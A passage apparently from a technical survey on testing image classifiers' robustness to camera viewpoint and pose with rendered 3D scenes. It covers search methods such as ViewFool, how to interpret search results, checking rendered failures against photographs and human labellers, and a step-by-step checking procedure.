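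$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(v)\big] + \lambda H(p).$$

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from the distribution. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the distribution's entropy $H$, which grows as the distribution spreads out. With $\lambda = 0$, the best distribution would shrink to a single point at the viewpoint with the highest loss.

ViewFool describes the distribution by a centre and a width for each of the six numbers. In each round, it draws 50 viewpoints, measures their losses, and adjusts the centres and widths to favour viewpoints with high losses. It does this for 100 rounds, so one object takes 5,000 renders.

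Dong and colleagues' method, ViewFool, uses neural radiance fields to test objects that have no 3D model. A neural radiance field is a network trained on about 100 images of one object from known positions to produce views from new positions. It is differentiable, but calculating gradients for one 400-by-400 image would have taken more than 300 GB of graphics memory, so ViewFool searches using only the classifier's losses.

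On 100 objects, 54% of random viewpoints fooled ResNet-50, compared with 92% of those from ViewFool's distributions with $\lambda = 0$ and 89% with $\lambda = 0.01$. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 48%, 85% and 82%. The entropy term lowered these rates by a few points but made the region of viewpoints much larger. For ResNet-50, the typical spread around the vertical axis rose from 4.6° to 21.6°.

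Dong and colleagues call their random viewpoints a "random search", but they averaged the results over all of them instead of keeping the worst. Since more than half of random viewpoints already caused an error, trying a few dozen would probably have found an error for most objects. ViewFool's real contribution is finding a region of viewpoints that cause errors. These regions also seem to cause errors on real objects. Dong and colleagues filmed eight objects with the camera moving around the predicted viewpoint, and ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of them. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange, which fits the earlier finding that round objects change little as they turn.

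A single distribution with one centre can describe only one bad region per run. If a chair is hard to recognise both from above and from behind, ViewFool may find only one of these. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) makes this criticism and adds that ViewFool is slow. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the single distribution with a mixture of several, in a method called GMVFool. They used it mainly to generate varied training images, and report that training on these made classifiers more robust to changes in viewpoint.

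### Cost and access

The methods differ in how many images they need and how much of the classifier the tester has to see:

| Method | What the tester needs from the classifier | Images per object | Variables searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | labels | any number | any number |
| Bayesian optimisation (Shu) | label probabilities | 500 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning (Shu) | label probabilities | 500, or 16,000 if a step is a batch | 9 |
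| Gradients | internal parameters, plus a differentiable renderer | one per step | thousands are possible |
| CMA-Search (Madan) | label probabilities | about 150 at ten per generation | 10 for the camera, 11 per light |
| ViewFool (Dong) | label probabilities | 5,000, plus about 100 to train the field | 6 |

Many commercial models return only a label or a sentence, so most of these methods cannot be used on them in their standard form. The tester could ask the same question several times and use the share of correct answers as a rough probability, though this takes more queries.

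Search methods also differ in how many images they can render at once, which image counts don't show. Basic Bayesian optimisation needs the result from each scene before it can choose the next. At 3DB's 15 seconds per detailed image, 500 steps would take about two hours for one object, however many processors the tester has. 3DB's full set of processors could render about 750,000 random scenes in that time. ViewFool can render the 50 viewpoints in each round together, so its 100 rounds would take about 25 minutes at 15 seconds per round. Testing many objects at once removes most of Bayesian optimisation's disadvantage, because each processor can work on a different object.

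Random sampling seems the best way to begin most tests, and it also provides starting points for a search. An adaptive search becomes worthwhile when failures are rare or each image takes a lot of computation.

### What a search result proves

A failure found by search proves that the classifier mislabels a particular object in a particular scene. This is true even if the search was lucky, because anyone with the same 3D model, settings and software can render the scene again. But the search must have recorded a wrong label. Shu and colleagues report probabilities, and with 55 classes a label with 13% probability can still be the most probable.

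A search that finds no errors is weak evidence that a classifier has none. Madan and colleagues showed this in an experiment that used simple numerical data instead of images. The gradient search used in earlier work found errors only when the data had more than about 60 dimensions, but CMA-Search also found them at 20. Anyone who relied on the gradient search would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers for lower-dimensional data were safe.

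The same search can give different results on different runs. When Madan and colleagues attacked one fairly robust network ten times, the share of starting points with a nearby error averaged 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A single run could easily have made the network look much better or worse than it was.

If a classifier correctly labels 500 randomly drawn scenes, we can rule out a failure rate above about 0.6%, by the rule of $3/N$ explained earlier. An adaptive search that finds no failures in 500 scenes gives no such limit, because it does not draw its scenes independently from a stated distribution.

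A stronger negative result requires a different method, such as ViewRS, from Ruan and colleagues. ViewRS calculates a certified radius around a viewpoint, a distance within which the label provably stays the same. If it uses randomised smoothing, as its name suggests, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and only for a version of the classifier that averages its answers over many slightly different viewpoints. The guarantee would also cover only the area around each tested viewpoint, while a search can range over the whole space.

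The outcome of a search doesn't give a failure rate. A search might find equally low scores for two classifiers even if one fails in a third of all scenes and the other in one of every 10,000. The share of errors among the tested scenes doesn't give the rate either, because it mostly depends on how quickly the search found a region of failures and how long it stayed there.

However, the tester can use the search result to measure a rate afterwards. Suppose the search points to a box of settings that fills a share $w$ of the whole space. The tester fixes the box and then draws new random scenes inside and outside it. If the failure rates are $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$, the overall rate is

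$$p = w f_{\text{in}} + (1 - w) f_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose the box fills 1/1,000 of the space, and 500 of 5,000 new scenes inside it fail while none of 5,000 outside it do. The box then adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. Ten thousand random scenes from the whole space would contain about one such failure. But the failure rate outside the box could still be up to about 0.06%, so the search has measured one known weakness precisely without ruling out others.

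### Comparing two classifiers

When a tester searches for failures in two classifiers separately, the classifiers are tested on different scenes, so a difference in their scores may come from the search. In the study by Shu and colleagues, ResNet34 did better than AlexNet with both search methods, but after 500 steps the gap was 11 points with reinforcement learning and 20 with Bayesian optimisation. The ranking is therefore more credible than the size of the gap.

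A classifier can also look robust because its failures are hard to find. If its probability for the correct label stays at almost 1 until the label suddenly changes, the search gets little information about which scene changes bring it closer to a failure. Using the raw class scores, which the classifier converts into probabilities, can reduce this problem because they often still change when the probabilities barely do.

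The tester should at least give every classifier the same objects, ranges and number of images, and repeat each search from several random starts. CMA-Search begins with scenes that the classifier labels correctly, and these will differ between a weak classifier and a strong one, so the comparison is fairer if the searches start only from scenes that both label correctly. The tester can then plot the share of objects with at least one failure against the number of images used, next to the same curve for random sampling.

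Testing each classifier on the scenes found against the other is also useful. Suppose the results are as follows (invented numbers):

| Scenes found by searching against | Classifier A wrong (%) | Classifier B wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 75 |
| Classifier B | 40 | 90 |

Classifier A is probably more robust than B, at least on scenes of this kind, because it correctly classifies most of B's hard scenes, while B fails on most of A's. Separate searches would make them look equally good, since each fails on 90% of its own hard scenes.

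Dong and colleagues also tested nine other classifiers on viewpoints found by searching for ResNet-50's failures. Error rates ranged from 60% for Swin-B to 90% for Mixer-B. These rates should be compared with those for random viewpoints, which already fool some classifiers about half the time.

The simplest way to test many classifiers on the same scenes is to fix a set in advance. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that photograph collections such as ObjectNet cannot measure worst-case performance. Dong and colleagues built ImageNet-V to measure this, using 10,000 images from the viewpoint regions that fooled ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested had scored 70–80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large transformer called MAE ViT-H.

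The set isn't neutral, even though every classifier is tested on it, because it consists of ResNet-50's weak points. ResNet-50 is bound to do badly on it, and classifiers that resemble ResNet-50 may do worse than those that fail on other scenes. A fixed set also can't reveal weaknesses specific to a new classifier. A fairer set would combine scenes found against several classifiers that aren't being compared. The tester could then report results on that set alongside accuracy on random scenes and the results of a new search against each classifier.

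## Checking rendered failures against photographs and people

A search can collect thousands of rendered failures, but some may not be evidence of a real weakness in the classifier. The classifier may mislabel a render because of something found only in renders, such as an unnaturally smooth surface, and still correctly label a photograph of the same scene. Researchers can test for this by photographing a real copy of the scene. The render may also show too little of the object for anyone to recognise it, which researchers can check by asking people to label the image.

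The reality gap is the difference between how a model behaves on rendered images and on photographs of the same scenes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) also applies the term to differences in how simulated and real vehicles move, and notes that the gap can change the result of an individual test.

Realistic-looking images do not guarantee a small gap. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a paper on reconstructing driving scenes, notes that standard measures of image quality describe how similar two images look, not whether a vision model responds to them similarly. In an extreme example from *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), researchers used generative models to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and a network could easily tell the copies from the originals. They then trained a classifier on correct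 labels for the copies and deliberately wrong ones for the photographs. It did badly on photographs, and no test on synthetic images alone would have revealed this. The setup was contrived, but it shows that rendered successes need checking as well as rendered failures.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues made the most direct check by building a detailed virtual copy of a real studio. They reproduced its shape and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a panorama. Some household objects came from a public collection that includes 3D models, and they bought and scanned others. They also adjusted the surfaces by hand, because scanning tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour.

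They tested ResNet-18 on renders of each object in realistic positions, then chose five scenes the model had labelled correctly and five it had mislabelled. To rebuild a scene, they put the real object in roughly the right place and used a phone app to overlay a see-through copy of the render on the camera view. They took the photograph once the two lined up.

ResNet-18 was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement was generally higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise surface settings might improve agreement for metal objects.

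Two further numbers describe the agreement. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly labelled renders whose photographs the classifier also labels correctly. The negative predictive value is the share of mislabelled renders whose photographs it also mislabels. Here is an invented set of 100 scenes with 85% agreement:

| | Photograph right | Photograph wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
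| Render right | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Render wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The positive predictive value is 45/50, or 90%, and the negative predictive value is 40/50, or 80%. The negative value matters most when looking for failures, because it is the share of rendered failures that also occur in photographs, and here the other 20% are false.

### What 85% agreement can support

Choosing equal numbers of successes and failures has one clear advantage. If the photographs' results had nothing to do with the renders', the expected agreement would be exactly 50%, however often the classifier was right on photographs. This holds for each object separately, so the 85% can't arise just because ResNet-18 finds some objects easy and others hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result is

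$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70.$$

The disadvantage is that this design fixes the rendered failure rate at 50%, so the result can't show how often the classifier would fail in the real room. Let $a$ be its accuracy on all the renders, before anyone selects scenes. Its failure rate on photographs of those scenes would be

$$p = a(1 - \text{PPV}) + (1 - a)\,\text{NPV},$$

where PPV and NPV are the two predictive values. Several pairs of values give 85% agreement in a balanced test, but they imply very different failure rates. The last column assumes that 10% of all renders fail:

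| PPV (%) | NPV (%) | Agreement in a balanced test (%) | Failure rate on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 85 | 7 |
| 90 | 80 | 85 | 17 |
| 70 | 100 | 85 | 37 |

Testers who want a failure rate therefore need both predictive values, plus the classifier's accuracy on the full set of renders. They also need to draw the scenes at random from the successes and from the failures. Leclerc and colleagues do not explain how they picked their five of each. If they favoured clear successes and confident errors, agreement would be lower for typical scenes.

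The differences between objects are also uncertain. With ten scenes per object, eight agreements give a 95% interval of about 49% to 94% for the agreement rate. The finding about metal is plausible because reflections are hard to copy, but this experiment provides only weak evidence for it.

Some of the 15% disagreement between renders and photographs may come from imperfect positioning rather than the graphics. The photographer held the phone by hand, and a small shift of the camera can change a classifier's label. Photographing every scene twice, with the object removed and replaced in between, would show how often the classifier's labels differ between two photographs of the same scene. If they differed 10% of the time, positioning could explain most of the 15%.

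The studio was probably also a favourable case, since few testers will model a room this carefully, and a downloaded object in front of a panorama may match reality less well. Still, the experiment is good evidence that many of ResNet-18's rendered failures were real. Dong and colleagues filmed objects from viewpoints predicted to be bad, and their videos support this conclusion.

### Moving a failure to another renderer

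Physically rebuilding a scene to photograph it is slow, and impractical if the scene includes an overturned bus. Rendering the same scene with different software is an easier check. If the failure disappears, it may have depended on how the original renderer draws light or surfaces.

Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, tested how well one kind of failure carries over from one renderer to another. In PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer with a simple model of light, they used gradients to alter the surface colours of ten objects until a classifier mislabelled them. They then moved the altered objects to SAILenv, a virtual environment built on the Unity game engine, which simulates materials and reflections more fully. Each object appeared in 60 views.

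The table gives the average loss as a share of the accuracy before the alteration, so 0.6 means accuracy fell by 60% of its starting value. The ranges cover three limits on how much the colours could change.

| Classifier | Loss in PyTorch3D | Loss in Unity |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.31–0.38 |

Roughly two thirds of the damage to MobileNetV2 carried over to Unity, but less than half of the damage to Inception-v3 did. The results varied greatly between objects. For Inception-v3, the loss for one object remained at the full 1.00 in Unity, while another object became slightly easier to recognise after the alteration. Allowing ten times as much change in colour hardly increased the average loss in Unity.

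These figures probably underestimate how well ordinary viewpoint failures would carry over. Meloni and colleagues tuned thousands of colour values to fool a classifier in one renderer, and a renderer that handles light differently can easily disrupt such a pattern. Turning a bus upside down is a much larger change, and the bus will look upside down in any renderer. The study is more relevant to failures that a tester finds by searching, especially with gradients, because the search may exploit quirks of the renderer.

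Changing the renderer can also cause recognition failures. MobileNetV2 recognised one of the unaltered objects in PyTorch3D but not in Unity. A tester should therefore re-render some correctly classified scenes along with the failures, to check whether the second renderer makes the objects harder to recognise in general.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

A tester who only wants to choose the best of several models needs synthetic images to rank the models correctly, even if the scores are inaccurate. If every model scores ten points lower on synthetic images than on photographs, the ranking is the same.

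Models did rank the same on photographs and synthetic images in a small study, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026). Seven multimodal models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, described 50 photographs and 50 synthetic images of Montreal street scenes in 30 categories, such as seating, vegetation and overall impression. Mushkani compared their answers with those of 12 local residents. All seven agreed less with the residents on the synthetic images, but their order by agreement was the same as on the photographs. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so an exact match is very unlikely to be luck.

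However, the synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion XL, not a 3D renderer, and they did not show the same scenes as the photographs. The lower agreement could be due to this difference in scenes. It could also be due to the human labels, since each image had only one to three annotators, and people may find synthetic streets harder to judge.

The gaps in accuracy between models may differ between photographs and synthetic images even if the models' ranking doesn't. *What's in Common?* (2025) tests whether multimodal models can find what several scenes have in common. Its synthetic images were generally harder than its photographs, but accuracy fell less for weaker models. A strong model's lead therefore tends to be smaller on the synthetic images, perhaps because the weaker models already had little accuracy to lose.

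Factors other than the graphics may explain why the synthetic images were difficult. The scenes included unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd relative sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. The paper also points out that models may have seen public benchmark images during training, which would raise their scores on older photographs and make new synthetic images look harder by comparison.

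Ranking models in the same order on renders as on photographs does not validate individual failures. Two models could keep the same order even if the scenes each failed on as renders were completely different from those it failed on as photographs.

### When the image no longer identifies the object

Even a perfect renderer would produce some false failures, because an accidental view, which hides an object's shape, can also hide what the object is, as with the bowls and barrels seen from below.

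Suppose a bowl $z_1$ in scene $s_1$ and a barrel $z_2$ in scene $s_2$ produce exactly the same image:

$$g(z_1, s_1) = g(z_2, s_2).$$

If a bowl and a barrel produce identical images, any classifier must give both the same label and get at least one wrong. A person would have the same problem. If the two objects are equally likely to have produced the image, nobody can expect to be right more than half the time. Real renders are seldom identical, and shading or surface detail may still help tell the objects apart, but the more similar two images are, the less a mistake reveals about the classifier.

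Shu and colleagues require every allowed scene to be one that people would label correctly. Yet they let their adversarial examiner move the camera from directly below to directly above every object, and they do not describe checking the images with people. Some of the low scores for bowls and barrels may come from images that people could not label either.

How often accidental views occur depends on how the tester samples the camera position. If the camera is spread evenly over a whole sphere, it is within 10° of the point directly below the bowl in only 0.8% of scenes. If the tester instead samples the elevation evenly between −90° and 90°, this happens in 5.6% of scenes, about seven times as often. Flat objects have more such views. A painting looks less than a tenth of its full width when the camera is within 5.7° of edge-on, which covers about 6% of the directions in a circle around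 it.

These views usually have little effect on an average score. A search for the lowest score is much more likely to find them, because the classifier gives the correct label a low probability there. Label checks therefore matter most for failures found by search.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues provide some evidence that accidental views differ from views that are merely rare in training data. The nine models' sets of accidental views had an average overlap of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for rare views. When many models struggle with the same view, the image itself may be ambiguous, whereas a failure by only one model is more likely to come from its training.

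The automatic grouping is not reliable enough to replace people, though. One human annotator labelled 1,000 views as accidental and 1,000 as not accidental. The groups computed from the models' features matched these labels 78% of the time on average, ranging from 69% for CLIP to 88% for DINO. CLIP's most probable label was correct for 40.2% of stable views of the ABO products and 0.8% of accidental ones. But because CLIP's groups matched the annotator's labels only 69% of the time, its accidental group probably contains quite a few views that a person could recognise.

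### People and models on unusual poses

An unusual view of an object is not necessarily ambiguous. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how well people recognise objects turned in unusual ways. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, first upright and then in 180 random rotations. For each object, they chose one rotated view that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, had labelled correctly and, for all but the six objects it always recognised, one that it had mislabelled. With the upright views, this made 147 images.

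Each of 24 people chose between two labels, one of them correct. Half the participants first saw images for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by a flickering pattern that interrupted further processing. Everyone then repeated the task with unlimited time and took about two seconds per image. The models made the same choices, with these results:

| Viewer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
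|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

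With unlimited viewing time, people beat the five image classifiers by 32 points on rotated objects. The lead fell to 21 points when people saw each image for 150 milliseconds, and to 3 points at 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds, people still recognised upright objects nearly as well as the models did, so the short exposure mainly harmed recognition of unusual poses.

The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the cleanest, because only the viewing time and the participants changed. In the unlimited condition, people had already seen the same images once and could read the two labels while looking. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have had little effect. Seeing the labels may have mattered more, because a person can check whether a puzzling shape could be a stretcher or a matchstick.

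More time may let people gather more evidence, or let later stages of visual processing influence earlier ones. This experiment can't settle which explanation is right. More time would not help the five image classifiers, because they process each image in a single pass. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) also links difficulty to time. In its tests of 3D shape perception, people's average response times rose from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds as a model called VGGT needed more of its layers to solve the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80.

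The selection of images made the task harder for the classifiers. On rotated views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. On those it had mislabelled, they averaged 54.2%, partly because the wrong option was EfficientNet's own wrong answer. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses in related work. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

$$0.855 \times 80.0 + 0.145 \times 54.2 \approx 76\%,$$

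which is a rough estimate for random poses, not an exact correction. People would still lead by over 20 points. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of images.

The computer rendering is unlikely to explain the classifiers' errors. When Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only 10° from their usual poses, the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%. This quick check doesn't rule out that an unnatural surface contributes to errors when the pose is already difficult.

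The scores are also much higher than in Alcorn's test because there were only two labels. Random guessing would score 50%, compared with 0.1% for a thousand labels. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because the wrong options were misleading and any answer outside the two options counted as an error.

Both Gemini models already nearly matched people on this task in 2024. The image classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures of rotated objects as one another. People who saw the objects for only 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the classifiers but failed on different pictures. For example, people found it hard to tell a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the classifiers told them apart correctly.

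*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests a related skill, judging how an ABO product has turned between views, and finds that models are still weak at it. Averaged over eight tasks, people scored 81.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 54.4%. A model can name an object correctly while misjudging how far it has turned, so this result does not show that GPT-5.4 would mislabel an overturned bus.

### A checking procedure

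A tester can check a set of rendered failures in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Confirm that the model recognises each object in an easy view. Turning the object by up to 10° should make little difference.
2. Show people a random sample of the failures, mixed with successes and without the model's answers. Let them look for as long as they like and name the object themselves, since a choice between two labels makes the task easier.
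3. Render the remaining failures, and some successes, with different software.
4. Rebuild a few scenes with real objects and photograph them.

The human labels can also correct the failure rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of renders, and people can name the object in 80% of its failures and 95% of its successes. After removing the unrecognisable scenes from both groups, the failure rate is

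$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

Several people should label each image, because a single person may simply not know the word for a crib or a corkscrew.

The comparison with a second renderer also needs a baseline. Suppose 60% of failures persist when the software changes, while 85% persist when the camera turns by one degree in the original renderer. The 15% lost to the camera turn roughly measures how unstable the failures already were, so only the further 25 percentage points suggest a difference between the renderers.

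For the photographs, the tester should first check that the model recognises the real object in an easy view. Ten rebuilt failures are enough to catch a serious problem with the renders. If the model mislabels all ten photographs, and the tester chose the scenes at random, the true share of failures that carry over is probably at least 74%, because

$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

Twenty out of twenty would raise that limit to 86%. Estimating the failure rate on photographs also requires rebuilding scenes that the model classified correctly as renders, and weighting those results by how often the model succeeds on the full set of renders.
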